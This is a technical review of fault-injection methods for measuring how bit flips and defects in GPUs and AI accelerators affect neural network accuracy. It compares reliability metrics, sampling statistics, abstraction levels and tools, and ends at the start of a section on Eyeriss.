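A(j) is the network's accuracy with a fault at site j, and p(j) is the share of all faults that land there. The weighting matters because a number that stays in the hardware for longer is more likely to be hit. For a weight, p(j) is the layer's share of the running time, multiplied by the share of flip-flops that hold weights, divided by the number of weights in the layer. If a layer takes two thirds of the time, weights occupy 30 percent of the flip-flops and the layer has 1,000 weights, each weight receives 0.02 percent of the faults. (To get the probability for a single bit, divide again by the number of bits in the weight.)

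That calculation assumes the hardware is always busy. In the team's simulations of two image classifiers, the chip was in use only 26 and 37 percent of the time. Accounting for idle time cut the error in the estimated RA from 4.3 to 0.7 percent for one network and from 6.4 to 1.6 percent for the other. Idle hardware raises RA for the same reason it lowers AVF.

*Thales* describes RA as the AVF of a neural network accelerator, but RA rises with resilience while AVF falls. A harmless fault adds nothing to AVF but contributes the network's normal accuracy to RA. An RA of 88 percent is therefore excellent for a network that normally scores 89 percent and poor for one that normally scores 99 percent.

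### Why the measures do not convert

| Measure | What it counts | Out of what |
|---|---|---|
| AVF | fault sites where a flip causes a failure | every bit in every cycle, idle or not |
| SVF | flips that cause a failure | flips in the results of executed instructions |
| Meta's PVF | right answers that turn wrong | injections into a chosen set of parameters |
| FIT | failures | a billion device-hours |
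| Relative accuracy loss | accuracy lost | fault-free accuracy |
| RA | correct answers | answers given after a fault has occurred |

Converting an SVF to an AVF requires knowing how long each result stays in its register, how many registers are empty, and what faults do in the caches and other structures that SVF doesn't cover. None of this is visible in software. Without it, even the ranking can be wrong, because one program can have a higher SVF than another but a lower AVF.

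Turning Meta's PVF into a FIT rate requires knowing where the chip stores each parameter, how long it stays there, how often bits in that memory flip, and whether ECC corrects them. A vendor could supply this data, but a researcher with only the trained model cannot work it out.

An average accuracy is even harder to convert, because it doesn't show how the loss is distributed across faults. Suppose a network's normal accuracy is 90 percent and its RA is 81 percent. Every fault might lower accuracy by 9 points, or one fault in ten might crash the chip, so that it gives no answers, while the other nine have no effect. If a failure means losing at least 20 points of accuracy, no fault is a failure in the first case and one in ten is in the second. No hardware data could distinguish the two cases from the RA alone, so the experimenter has to publish the results for individual faults.

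### When a classifier has failed

All of these measures except relative accuracy loss and RA need a rule for what counts as a failure. For an image classifier, the strictest rule counts any change in the scores, and a looser one counts only a change in the top answer. The next table uses invented counts to show how much the number of failures can depend on the rule in one experiment with 1,000 faults and a different image for each.

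| Criterion | Faults | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|
| any score changes | 400 | 40% |
| the top answer changes | 12 | 1.2% |
| a right answer turns wrong | 8 | 0.8% |
| net loss of right answers | 7 | 0.7 points |

In the other four cases where the top answer changed, the network was already wrong. One fault happened to correct it, and three replaced one wrong answer with another. A study that compares the top answer with the golden run counts all 12 changes, while Meta's PVF counts only the 8 that made a correct answer wrong. Accuracy falls by a net 7 answers because the correction offsets one of those 8 losses.

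Real experiments show a similar gap. Tonetto and colleagues simulated the image classifier ResNet-50 running on an 8-by-8 *systolic array*, a grid of multiply-and-add units that pass numbers to their neighbours. When they flipped bits in the registers that hold weights, 37 to 72 percent of the faults corrupted the layer's output, depending on the unit. Yet only 0.34 percent of faults in the array changed the network's top answer. The ratio between these figures is more than a hundred to one, but it is only a rough guide, because they come from different sets of faults and later layers may cancel some of the damage before it reaches the scores.

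The size of the error explains part of this. He and colleagues studied faults that corrupted a single value in a layer's output. Under 4 percent of the faults gave a wrong final answer when the value changed by 100 or less, compared with over 45 percent when it changed by more. A rule that counts any change treats these small and large errors alike.

An AVF can be calculated with either rule. Yang and colleagues count any difference in the output, while Tonetto and colleagues count only changed top answers. Ruospo, Sonza Reorda and colleagues use separate names in *An Effective Iterative Statistical Fault Injection Methodology for Deep Neural Networks*, with SDC for corruption that reaches the output and SDC-1 for a changed top answer.

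A third approach counts a fault as a failure only if it lowers accuracy by a set amount. *Thales* used this approach to compare RA with FIT rates for ten networks. With a threshold of 20 percent, the correlation between the two measures was −0.90, close to the −1 of a perfect match. At 40 percent it was only −0.53, so the networks that did best on one measure often didn't do best on the other.

Which of the two basic criteria is better depends on the purpose. Users care about the top answer. Counting any change in the scores reveals more about the chip, because the result doesn't depend on how close the decisions were, but it includes many errors that nobody would notice. Experimenters see both in the same run, so reporting both would take almost no extra work.

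### How many faults to inject

Testing every possible fault is rarely practical. Schirmeier and colleagues considered a program that runs for one second on a simple 1-gigahertz processor and uses one mebibyte of memory. Testing all 8.4 × 10¹⁵ combinations of memory bit and clock cycle would take about 266 million years of computing. They calculated that injecting one fault per run is enough, at least for independent memory flips, because the chance of one flip in a real run is about 1 in 10 trillion and two flips are more than a trillion times less likely.

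Researchers therefore inject a random sample, much as a pollster interviews a sample of voters. Leveugle, Calvez and colleagues (2009), in *Statistical Fault Injection*, noted that papers never said how much confidence their samples deserved, and showed how to calculate it. When the list of possible faults is very long, the number of injections needed is

n = z² × p × (1 − p) ÷ e²

Here p is the failure rate, e is the acceptable margin of error, and z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence or 2.58 for 99 percent. The standard deviation of a measured rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). The margin e is z times that, and solving for n gives the formula. Since nobody knows p in advance, the cautious choice is 0.5, which makes n as large as possible.

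Yang and colleagues made 3,000 injections for each estimate. With p at 0.5, the margin at 99 percent confidence is 2.58 × √(0.25/3,000), or about 0.0235, which matches the ±2.35 percent they report.

This margin is in percentage points, which is a problem for rare failures. An estimate of 50 percent, give or take 2.35 points, is good enough for most purposes. If the true rate is 1 percent, the margin from 3,000 injections shrinks to about 0.47 points, but the plausible range still runs from 0.53 to 1.47 percent, and the top is nearly three times the bottom. To know a rate to within a tenth of its own value at 99 percent confidence, an experimenter needs:

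| True failure rate | Injections needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 670 |
| 10% | about 6,000 |
| 1% | about 66,000 |
| 0.1% | about 665,000 |
| 0.01% | about 6.7 million |

Each time failures become ten times rarer, the experiment has to be about ten times as large. Better protection makes failures rarer, so the best-protected chips need the largest experiments.

Ruospo, Sonza Reorda and colleagues could check their sampled results against the true rate because they also injected every possible stuck-at fault in the weights of ResNet-20, a small image classifier. It has 268,346 weights of 32 bits, so there were 17,174,144 faults, and injecting them all took 37 days. Of these faults, 1.16 percent were critical, meaning that they changed the top answer. Doing the same for a larger network, MobileNetV2, took 54 days, and 1.11 percent of the faults were critical.

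The team then tried to recover the 1.16 percent from samples. Their method starts with a small batch, replaces the cautious 0.5 with the failure rate measured so far, and adds faults until the margin is narrow enough:

| Margin at 99% confidence | Injections with p = 0.5 | Injections with the updated rate |
|---|---|---|
| ±1 point | 16,625 | 980 |
| ±0.1 points | 1,517,100 | 69,959 |
| ±0.01 points | 15,567,517 | 5,255,416 |

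The savings are real, but 980 injections give only a rough estimate. A result of 1.16 percent, give or take a point, is consistent with a network that hardly ever fails and with one that fails 2 percent of the time. Comparing two networks is harder still, because both results have a margin of error. An experimenter would need roughly 600,000 injections into each network before the gap between ResNet-20's 1.16 percent and MobileNetV2's 1.11 percent exceeded the gap's own 99 percent margin of error.

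The formula fails when no injection does harm. Jiao and colleagues report that a single flip in most embedding tables has a PVF of less than 0.0001 percent, based on a million injections per table. One failure in a million would be exactly 0.0001 percent, so they must have seen none in those tables. With no failures in n trials, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which here is 0.0003 percent. The tables are clearly robust, but the experiment can't show that their PVF is below 0.0001 percent.

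### What a sample represents

A sample of faults represents only the list from which it was drawn. This matters even within one network. *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections* (Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues, 2023) drew 16,625 faults from the whole of ResNet-20, enough for a margin of error of 1 percentage point. Only 27 of them fell in the first layer, because that layer has 432 weights. For a rate near one half, 27 injections give a margin of about 25 percentage points, so the sample is nearly useless for estimating that layer's rate.

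Other researchers had used samples of this kind to identify the most vulnerable layer or bit. Doing that properly requires a separate sample for each layer or bit. For ResNet-20, an error margin of 1 percentage point in every layer requires 307,650 injections, and the same margin for every bit position in every layer requires almost 4.9 million. The team cut the last figure to 207,837 by estimating in advance how much damage each bit could do, based on how far flipping it would move the weight. Flips in the lowest bits hardly change a weight, so those bits need few tests.

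A uniform sample of a network's numbers also differs from a uniform sample of hardware faults. In *Thales*, a weight in the first convolutional layer of the object-detection network YOLOv3 was about 60 times as likely to receive a fault as one in the twelfth. An experimenter who samples weights uniformly has to multiply each result by the probability of that fault, so a few likely sites dominate the average. After several thousand uniform samples, the estimated accuracies of three networks were still well above 100 percent. Sampling each site in proportion to its probability solves most of the problem, because likely faults are then sampled more often and a plain average is correct. But the probabilities come from the hardware, so experimenters who have only the software cannot use this method.

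The test images are a sample too. The simulation that checked the RA estimates for two classifiers used 20 images, and injecting more faults would not make those images represent all the close and easy decisions a network makes in use. The published margin covers only the error from sampling fault sites. If the fault list contains only stuck-at faults in weights, as ResNet-20's did, even a margin of 0.01 points provides no information about the effect of a fault in the scheduler.

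## Where faults are injected, and whether the levels agree

Engineers can describe a running neural network at several levels of detail, called *abstraction levels*. From highest to lowest, these are numbers and operations, instructions, registers and caches, logic gates, and silicon. An experimenter can inject a fault at any of them. Injecting faults at higher levels is faster and requires less knowledge of the chip, while injecting them at lower levels reaches more of the places where real faults occur. *Calibrating the Checksum* (2026), a paper on detecting errors in matrix multiplication, points out that the choice of level limits the conclusions that the results can support.

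### From the network's numbers to the silicon

PyTorchFI is a typical tool for the top level. It injects faults into networks built with PyTorch, a widely used software library for neural networks, by changing a stored weight or a layer's output while the network runs. It works on any chip that runs PyTorch, but the result is practically the same on all of them because the tool changes the network's numbers, not the hardware. Researchers can use it to find a network's most sensitive layers, but not to compare chips.

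NVBitFI, which NVIDIA officially supports, works one level down, on the instructions that a GPU executes. It adds code to a compiled program, waits for a chosen instruction to finish and flips a bit in the register that holds the result. The program runs on a real GPU, which makes this level fast enough for large models. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, for example, injected faults into the instructions of language models. An instruction's result may be a memory address rather than one of the network's numbers, so a flip can crash the program. NVBitFI cannot reach caches, registers that the program isn't using, or the part of an instruction that specifies the operation. It supports only NVIDIA GPUs, and only their general-purpose instructions.

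The next level is the *microarchitecture*, the arrangement of registers, caches and other units inside a chip. In *gpuFI-4*, Sartzetakis, Papadimitriou and Gizopoulos (2022) presented an injection tool for this level because studies of ordinary processors had shown that software-level tests could mislead designers. The tool runs programs on GPGPU-Sim, an open-source simulator of NVIDIA GPUs. It flips bits in registers, the memory that threads share, and three kinds of cache, but not in the schedulers or arithmetic circuits. NVIDIA did not write the simulator, so it may differ in detail from the real chips.

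*Register-transfer level* (RTL) code is much closer to the finished chip. It specifies every register and what each one passes on at each clock tick. A gate-level description goes further and lists the individual logic gates. An experimenter with either description can inject a fault almost anywhere, including the schedulers, and see failures that changing a network's numbers can't produce. *RTL Fault Injection of a Deployed Graph Neural Network Trigger* describes an earlier study of stuck-at faults in a grid of processing elements, where stalls, timeouts and early terminations were more common than losses of accuracy.

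Hardware simulation is slow. Ruospo, Matana Luza and colleagues report in *Pros and Cons of Fault Injection Approaches for the Reliability Assessment* (2021) that simulating one inference of a seven-layer network can take about 25 minutes. At that speed, a sample of 16,625 faults with one image each would take 289 days if the simulations ran one after another. Experimenters therefore run fewer simulations. *Analyzing and Mitigating the Impact of Permanent Faults on a Systolic Array* (2018) simulated an array of 65,536 multiply-and-add units gate by gate, and repeated each experiment only ten times with faults in different places. RTL simulation also requires the chip's design, which vendors rarely publish, so outside researchers mostly use open designs such as Gemmini, a systolic array, or NVIDIA's NVDLA.

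A particle beam test needs no model of the chip and works on any chip that fits in front of the beam. The particles hit every part of the circuit, including parts that nobody thought to simulate. Papadimitriou and Gizopoulos (2021), in *Demystifying the System Vulnerability Stack*, consider the resulting failure rates very precise, but note that a beam test doesn't reveal the cause of a failure. Beam testing is the most expensive method, according to Ruospo and colleagues. Researchers have to pay for time at a radiation facility and build a special test setup, and they can rarely reuse the irradiated chips. The test covers only faults caused by radiation, not manufacturing defects or ageing.

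A beam test needs a finished chip, and complete RTL code exists only shortly before a design goes to manufacture, so designers who want to decide early which parts to protect have to use a microarchitecture simulator or something coarser.

### How the level can change a ranking

An invented example shows how two levels can rank the same two programs in opposite orders. Both programs run on a GPU with 100 registers. Some registers hold numbers from the calculation, some hold memory addresses, and the rest are empty.

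| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Registers holding numbers | 10 | 40 |
| Registers holding addresses | 5 | 20 |
| Empty registers | 85 | 40 |
| Flips in numbers that corrupt the output | 20% | 10% |
| Flips in addresses that crash the program | 80% | 40% |
| Failure rate when only numbers flip | 20% | 10% |
| Failure rate when any register in use can flip | 40% | 20% |
| Failure rate when any register can flip | 6% | 12% |

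A tool that flips only the calculation's numbers never causes a crash. An instruction-level tool also flips addresses, which can cause crashes. If it flips all the registers in use equally often, 15 flips in program A cause 2 corrupted outputs and 4 crashes on average, a failure rate of 40 percent. A particle of radiation can hit any of the 100 registers, including the empty ones, where it does no harm, so only 6 percent of hits make program A fail.

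A is half as vulnerable as B, but the instruction-level test makes it look twice as vulnerable. B tolerates errors in the data it uses better than A does, but it keeps four times as much data in the registers.

### Eleven programs at two levels

Yang and colleagues checked how often such reversals happen on GPUs. They tested 11 programs from two standard benchmark collections, for tasks such as image processing, linear algebra and physics simulation. They measured AVF, the probability that a flip anywhere in the chip's storage causes a failure, using gpuFI-4 on a simulated Quadro GV100. They measured SVF, which covers only flips in the results of instructions, using NVBitFI on a real Tesla V100. Both GPUs belong to NVIDIA's Volta generation, and their registers and caches are very similar. The SVF experiments took 10 machine-days, while the AVF experiments took 1,258, or nearly three and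 a half years on a single processor core.

The 11 programs form 55 pairs. In 23 of them, or 42 percent, the program with the higher SVF had the lower AVF. A random ranking would reverse half of the pairs on average, and with only 11 programs, the SVF ranking can't be statistically distinguished from a random one. The team also compared the programs' 23 *kernels*, the separate routines that a program runs on the GPU, and found reversals in 109 of 253 pairs, or 43 percent.

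SVF can mislead an engineer deciding which program to protect first. About 74 percent of the instruction-level faults injected into LUD, a linear-algebra program, silently corrupted its output. In the AVF experiments, however, LUD's rate of silent corruption was extremely low, and another program, HotSpot, was more vulnerable overall. HotSpot uses the GPU's registers and caches more heavily, so a fault there is more likely to hit live data.

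AVF includes caches, which NVBitFI can't reach, and this might make the comparison unfair. Yang and colleagues also compared SVF with the AVF of the registers alone, and again found 23 reversals. This check adds little, because registers make up most of the storage in their model and so largely determine the overall AVF. When they compared the AVF of the caches with an SVF based only on values loaded from memory, 32 of the 55 pairs were reversed.

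Caches can hide a fault or prevent software from catching it. A cache holds copies of data from a slower memory. If a bit flip damages a copy and the GPU then discards it, the next instruction that needs the data loads a correct copy and the fault disappears. But if the damaged data is a finished result waiting to be written to memory, the error reaches the output without any instruction reading it. An instruction-level tool can't reproduce either case.

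Yang and colleagues treat the AVF results as the ground truth, but these also come from simulations and cover only storage. The simulated GPU has no error-correcting code (ECC), while real GPUs protect most of this storage. Leaving out ECC makes sense for designers who have yet to decide what to protect, but the ranking may not apply to a GPU on sale. Yang and colleagues also don't test whether the reversals exceed the sampling error. Each rate comes from 3,000 injections, so some programs with similar rates may have changed places by chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the reversal of LUD and HotSpot, where the gap was wide on both measures.

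The problem also occurs in CPUs. Papadimitriou and Gizopoulos had earlier found that software-level and full-system results disagreed in 14 percent of program pairs on one Arm processor and 29 percent on another. Yang and colleagues attribute the higher figure for GPUs mainly to their large register files, which programs often leave partly empty.

### Triple redundancy

Yang and colleagues then protected the programs with *triple modular redundancy*, which does every calculation three times and takes a majority vote, so two correct results override a wrong one. They made three copies of the input data and ran three times as many threads.

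The protection eliminated silent corruption as measured by SVF, but a considerable amount remained as measured by AVF. The AVF measurements also showed more silent corruption in one kernel of the image-processing program SRADv1 than before the protection was added. Some of the remaining errors came from bit flips in finished results waiting in a cache. Software protection can't correct these because no instruction reads the data again.

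Triple redundancy also increased detected errors and timeouts in most kernels. The protected programs used three times as much memory, so a flipped address had more chances to cause an illegal access. For two kernels, total AVF was higher with protection than without it, although SVF improved slightly for one of them, from a program called BackProp.

The protected programs also ran for about three times as long, which exposed them to more faults per run. AVF doesn't account for this because it is a probability per fault. If protection cut a kernel's AVF from 2 to 1 percent, the kernel would have 1.5 times as many failures per run as without protection. The protection reduces failures per run only if it cuts the AVF to less than a third of its original value.

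Papadimitriou and Gizopoulos had found the same problem on an Arm processor. They protected a program called sha by duplicating instructions and using a special encoding for its data, which made it 2.1 times slower. The program's SVF fell from 87.4 to 26.3 percent, not counting faults that the protection detected, but its AVF rose from 2.3 to 3.0 percent, mainly because of additional crashes.

### Protections for neural networks

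Esposito, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison for neural networks in *Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions on the Assessment of DNN SW Hardening*. They tested three image classifiers (LeNet-5, MobileNetV2 and ResNet-18), each with no protection and with three software protections (Ranger, Swap ReLU6 and Adaptive Clipper). All three protections limit how large values in the network can get, so that a flipped exponent bit can't pass an enormous value on to later layers.

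At the network level, the team used a version of PyTorchFI to flip single bits in the weights. At the instruction level, they adapted NVBitFI to inject stuck-at faults into registers and into the inputs and outputs of arithmetic units. They tested all 12,032 possible faults of this kind for one thread on one of the GPU's multiprocessors.

Critical silent corruption, meaning a changed prediction, occurred in no more than 10 percent of cases in the network-level tests, but in up to 31 percent in the instruction-level tests. Faults in registers also caused crashes and hangs, in up to 47.5 percent of cases for MobileNetV2, mostly because a corrupted address led to an illegal memory access. The network-level tests produced no crashes or hangs. For ResNet-18, the protections appeared to make hardly any difference in the network-level tests, but Ranger and Adaptive Clipper increased critical corruption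 in the instruction-level tests.

The level of injection is not the only difference between these tests. A flipped weight is one wrong number, whereas a stuck bit in a register can corrupt many results, so part of the increase from 10 to 31 percent may simply reflect a more severe fault. To make a fairer comparison, Esposito and colleagues measured how often the stuck bits changed a value and then flipped bits in the network at similar rates. These are the accuracies of MobileNetV2 at the lower of two fault rates:

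| Protection | Flips in weights | Flips in layer outputs | Stuck bits in arithmetic units | Stuck bits in registers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 76.4% | 71.2% | 58.3% | 73.0% |
| Adaptive Clipper | 73.8% | 55.6% | 66.2% | 72.2% |
| Swap ReLU6 | 84.1% | 66.2% | 62.6% | 71.6% |
| Ranger | 76.9% | 71.6% | 75.2% | 78.0% |

In network-level tests, Swap ReLU6 did best when bits flipped in the weights, but Ranger did best, narrowly, when bits flipped in the layer outputs. Ranger also did best in both instruction-level tests. The winner therefore changed with where the bits flipped, even within the same level.

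Two inconsistencies in the paper make its exact rankings hard to trust. The fault-free accuracy of the Swap ReLU6 version of MobileNetV2 is 82.46 percent in the network-level tests but 72.80 percent in the instruction-level tests. The lower figure matches the one for ResNet-18, so it may be a copying error. In the results section, Adaptive Clipper is the best protection against critical corruption at the instruction level and Swap ReLU6 is the best at the network level, but the conclusion reverses them for MobileNetV2. Either way, the best protection differs between the two levels.

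The two campaigns also ran on different GPUs. The instruction-level tests took about 96 hours on a workstation with an RTX 3060 Ti, and the network-level tests took about 3 hours on a cluster with V100s. Because the hardware differed, these times don't show how much faster the network-level method is. The choice of GPU should hardly affect the network-level accuracies, but it could affect the instruction-level ones, because the same network may use registers differently on another GPU.

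### Tools that combine speed and detail

*Estimating Silent Data Corruption Rates* (2020) explains that injecting faults at one level is rarely enough, because an evaluator needs a detailed hardware model to determine what a particle strike does and a fast tool to follow the resulting error through the application. Hybrid tools simulate the hardware in detail only where the fault occurs and run the rest of the network in ordinary software.

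He and colleagues designed their hybrid, FIdelity, for temporary faults in an accelerator's flip-flops, the one-bit cells in its logic. For each kind of flip-flop, they work out which of a layer's outputs depend on its value at a given moment. This requires a block diagram and the order in which the chip does its calculations, but not the RTL code. The version of NVDLA they studied has 16 multiply-and-add units. Each input goes to all 16 units at once, so a flip in an input just before the multipliers makes 16 outputs wrong. Each weight stays in place for up to 16 steps, so the number of wrong outputs depends on when the flip happens. These are the results for a convolutional layer:

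| Contents of the flip-flop | Share of flip-flops | Wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|
| inputs and weights on their way to on-chip memory | 7.3% | all that use the value |
| inputs near the multipliers | 16.2% | 16 |
| weights near the multipliers | 21.6% | 1 to 16 |
| sums and finished outputs | 37.9% | 1 |
| control signals for individual values | 5.7% | 1 |
| control signals for the whole layer | 11.3% | many, assumed to cause a failure |

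To check FIdelity, He and colleagues injected 60,000 faults into an RTL simulation of NVDLA, 10,000 for each of six network layers. Of these, 10,028 had an effect. In all 8,262 cases where the fault was in a flip-flop that held data, FIdelity predicted the same wrong outputs and values as the simulation. In 138 cases involving control signals for individual values, it identified the affected output but not the wrong value, because it fills in a random number. For control signals that affect a whole layer, it counts every active fault as a failure, although about 9.5 percent of such faults were harmless in the simulation.

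This is strong evidence that FIdelity correctly predicts what happens when a fault takes effect. The case-by-case comparison doesn't test FIdelity's estimate of how often a flip-flop is idle, which also affects the predicted failure rate. The method is fast enough that the team ran another 46 million experiments in software, which would have been impossible at the register-transfer level.

Tonetto and colleagues kept the RTL simulation in their tool, ENFOR-SA, but limited it to the array that multiplies matrices. PyTorch runs the network until it reaches the layer with the fault. The tool then sends one small block of the matrix multiplication to a simulation of Gemmini's array, flips a bit there and returns the result to PyTorch. For the first layer of the image classifier ResNet-50 on an 8-by-8 array, simulating the whole chip took an hour and 16 minutes, while simulating only the array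 took under 6 seconds. The array-only simulation was 569 times faster on average across five array sizes. In complete experiments on ten networks, ENFOR-SA took only 6 percent longer than flipping bits in software alone.

ENFOR-SA can reproduce faults in hardware signals that don't correspond to any number in the network. For example, each unit in Gemmini's array has a signal that controls when it takes over the running total of the unit above. If that signal flips during a calculation, the unit replaces its own total with the one from above. The wrong signal then travels down the column and causes the same error in every unit below, so a fault near the top corrupts more results than one near the bottom.

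To validate ENFOR-SA, Tonetto and colleagues ran random matrix multiplications with the same faults in it and in HDFIT, an established injection tool, and got identical outputs. Because both tools simulated the same array, the test shows that ENFOR-SA injects faults correctly but not that the simulated array behaves like a manufactured chip. ENFOR-SA also leaves out faults in the rest of the chip, such as the on-chip memory and the circuits that move data to the array.

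Taheri, Daneshtalab and colleagues (2024), in *SAFFIRA*, replaced the circuit with equations. In the systolic array they model, each unit calculates one output by adding a product to its running total at every step:

new total = old total + (a × b)

Each unit receives *a* from the unit to its left and *b* from the unit above, then passes both on. To inject a fault, the experimenter changes a value at a chosen place and time, and the equations determine which units receive it. If *a* is changed in the third column of a row, the first two columns have already used the correct value, but every later column in that row receives the wrong one.

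SAFFIRA completed 16.3 simulations per second, compared with 0.007 for an RTL simulation. Taheri and colleagues say this speed comes "without compromising accuracy", but neither their paper nor a longer one of the same name by Pappalardo, Bellarmino and colleagues (2025) compares the tool's wrong outputs with those of an RTL simulation. Tonetto and colleagues say the equations miss faults in control signals and the connections between units. FIdelity is therefore the best validated of the three tools, although He and colleagues checked it on only one chip design, against a simulation instead of a physical chip.

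### Where a coarse tool is good enough

Researchers who inject faults in software often accept that their failure rates are wrong in absolute terms, but assume the rates still show which of two programs or networks is more vulnerable.

Tonetto and colleagues' results give this assumption some support. They measured ten image classifiers both with ENFOR-SA and with bit flips in software variables. The software rates were on average more than five times as high, but 37 of the 45 pairs of networks were in the same order with both methods. Seven pairs were reversed, and one was tied in the software results. The agreement is much better than Yang and colleagues found, perhaps because all ten networks ran similar calculations on the same small array.

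But even here, a large difference in software can be misleading, especially between networks of different types. Two of the ten networks were vision transformers, which use a different design from the other eight. Their software rates were about 11 times their RTL rates, compared with 1.6 to 5.5 times for the others. The transformer DeiT-T appeared almost four times as vulnerable as MobileNetV2 in software (9.95 against 2.67 percent), but slightly less vulnerable in the RTL simulation (0.91 against 1.00 percent).

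For GPU programs, information about the hardware can sometimes make a coarse result reliable. Yang and colleagues found 40 pairs of kernels in which one kernel had both a lower SVF and lower use of the GPU's resources. In all 40, that kernel also had the lower AVF. This check is useful and takes little computation, but it leaves the other 213 pairs undecided. Tyagi and colleagues also used hardware data in *Thales*, and their weighted estimates came close to RTL results for a simulated 32-by-32 array.

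Coarse injection is also reasonable for testing whether software can detect a given error. *Calibrating the Checksum*, for instance, changes numbers directly in a matrix multiplication to test an error-detecting checksum. This works because the checksum will catch or miss a particular wrong number regardless of which circuit produced it. Measuring the share of real hardware errors it would catch requires a lower-level test, because that share depends on the circuits.

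The evidence that the levels agree is much weaker for comparisons of protections. A protection can make a program run longer and use more memory, which exposes it to more faults, and a software-level test ignores this added exposure. Two studies, one by Yang and colleagues and one by Papadimitriou and Gizopoulos, found protections that looked helpful in software but increased the program's vulnerability in a hardware simulation.

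Coarse tools are worst at comparing chips. SVF is independent of the microarchitecture by definition, so it can't show that one design handles faults better than another that runs the same instructions. Papadimitriou and Gizopoulos tried to improve a similar measure by adding data on the kinds of error that each of four Arm processors passes to its software. For most programs, the improved measure still gave nearly the same result on all four processors, while the full simulations showed clear differences.

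A buyer who wants to compare an NVIDIA GPU with another company's accelerator therefore has few options. PyTorchFI may run on both chips, but it tests neither chip's hardware. NVBitFI and gpuFI-4 support only NVIDIA GPUs, and an RTL comparison would require both companies to share their designs. A particle beam can test both chips in the same way, but only for faults caused by radiation.

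## Why the same fault does different damage on different chip designs

All AI accelerators multiply matrices, but they divide the work among their multipliers in different ways. A defective multiplier can therefore corrupt a single result on one chip and a whole column of results on another.

### One defective multiplier in a 4×4 array

To multiply a 4×4 matrix of inputs by a 4×4 matrix of weights, a chip computes 16 outputs. Each output is the sum of four products, so the chip does 64 multiplications. In a systolic array with 16 multipliers, each multiplier does four of them. Which four depends on the *data flow*, the way numbers move through the array. *Systolic Array Data Flows for Efficient Matrix Multiplication in Deep Neural Networks* (2024) distinguishes three data flows, which differ in whether the weights, the inputs or the outputs stay in place.

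In a *weight-stationary* array, each element holds one weight. Inputs move from left to right, and running totals move down the columns. Venkatasubramanian, Wan and Cadambe (2026), in *FLARE*, give the formula for the output of column *j*, which for four rows is

y_j = (w_1j × x_1) + (w_2j × x_2) + (w_3j × x_3) + (w_4j × x_4)

Suppose the multiplier in row 2, column 3 is defective. It multiplies its weight by one number from every row of inputs, and each wrong product is added to a sum passed down column 3. All four outputs in that column can be wrong, while the other 12 are correct.

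In an *output-stationary* array, each element keeps the running total for one output, and the weights and inputs move past it. The same defective multiplier now does all four multiplications for a single output, so only 1 of the 16 outputs can be wrong. (If the inputs stay in place, the same reasoning gives a wrong row of four.)

The defect corrupts four products in every case. If it adds 8 to each product, the weight-stationary array produces four outputs that are each 8 too high, and the output-stationary array produces one that is 32 too high. The single larger error can still do more harm, because large errors are more likely than small ones to change a network's answer.

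The gap between the two data flows widens as the array grows:

| | 4×4 array | 128×128 array |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 16 | 16,384 |
| Wrong outputs if weights stay in place | 4 (25%) | 128 (0.78%) |
| Wrong products in each of them | 1 of 4 | 1 of 128 |
| Wrong outputs if outputs stay in place | 1 (6.25%) | 1 (0.006%) |
| Wrong products in it | 4 of 4 | 128 of 128 |

Real matrices are often larger than the array, so the chip cuts them into blocks and processes them in turn. The defective multiplier takes part in every full block, so the percentages stay the same. On a weight-stationary array with 128 columns, a defect in column 3 spoils columns 3, 131, 259 and 387 of an output with 512 columns. *Monitor Placement for Fault Localization in Deep Neural Network Accelerators* (2023) points out that the same defect also affects the next layer of the network, because that layer runs on the same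 array.

According to *eFAT* (2023), each column of a weight-stationary array can hold weights from only one filter or neuron at a time. A filter is a small set of weights used to detect one pattern anywhere in an image. A defect in one column can therefore distort one filter's results across the whole image without affecting the other filters in the block.

The damage from an error can depend on which column of a weight matrix it affects. In *Special Session*, Kundu, Basu and colleagues (2021) flipped the sign bits of 20 weights in one column of a small classifier's weight matrices, then repeated the test for other columns. The classifier had ten possible answers, so its last layer used only the first ten columns. Errors in any of those ten lowered accuracy by similar amounts, but errors in later columns had almost no effect.

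### Defects on the wires between elements

A defect on a wire between neighbouring elements can spread further than one in a multiplier. In the weight-stationary 4×4 array, a stuck bit on an input wire at the left edge affects every column and can spoil all 16 outputs. In the output-stationary array, the same fault can spoil the four outputs in its row. The figure of 1 in 16 for an output-stationary array therefore applies to a defective multiplier, but not to every defect.

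Pappalardo, Ruospo and colleagues (2023), in *A Fault Injection Framework for AI Hardware Accelerators*, simulated output-stationary arrays of 7×7, 14×14 and 28×28 elements running part of the image classifier LeNet-5. They held single bits of the elements' inputs at 0 or 1. Weights entered at the top and moved down, and stuck bits in the weights did more harm the nearer they were to the top. Likewise, stuck bits in the other inputs, which entered from the left, did more harm the nearer they were to the left.

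*Algorithmic Strategies for Sustainable Reuse of Neural Network Accelerators with Permanent Faults* (2024) describes separate tests of faults in the wire from an element to its right-hand neighbour, the wire to the element below and the weight register. The arrays ranged from 8×8 to 256×256, but each size ran a different network, so differences in the results between sizes could also be due to the networks.

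A temporary flip in a stored weight spoils only the outputs calculated after it, and the next set of weights overwrites the error.

Kundu and colleagues explain that a chip with loosely connected elements can also isolate a permanent defect by switching off the faulty element and routing data around it. This is harder in a systolic array like the TPU's, where every element depends on its neighbours.

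### The same defect in a GPU

A GPU cuts a large output matrix into tiles and assigns them to groups of threads. Recent NVIDIA GPUs compute the tiles in *tensor cores*, units that multiply small matrices. A defective multiplier in one tensor core can affect every tile the core computes, and GPU errors do tend to recur at regular intervals across groups of threads.

The GPU's scheduler decides which tiles go to the faulty core. In *Reliability and Security of AI Hardware*, Gnad, Gotthard and colleagues simulate a GPU with 28 tensor cores and one with 4, each with a single faulty core, under two scheduling policies. Both the number of cores and the policy changed where the errors appeared. If the scheduler divides the work evenly, the faulty core handles about 1 in 28 tiles on the larger GPU and 1 in 4 on the smaller one.

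Google's first TPU had a single unit of 65,536 multipliers and a deterministic execution model, according to *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (2017). The same program should therefore send the same calculations through a defective multiplier on every run. On a GPU, the affected part of the output can change when other work changes the schedule.

### Eyeriss

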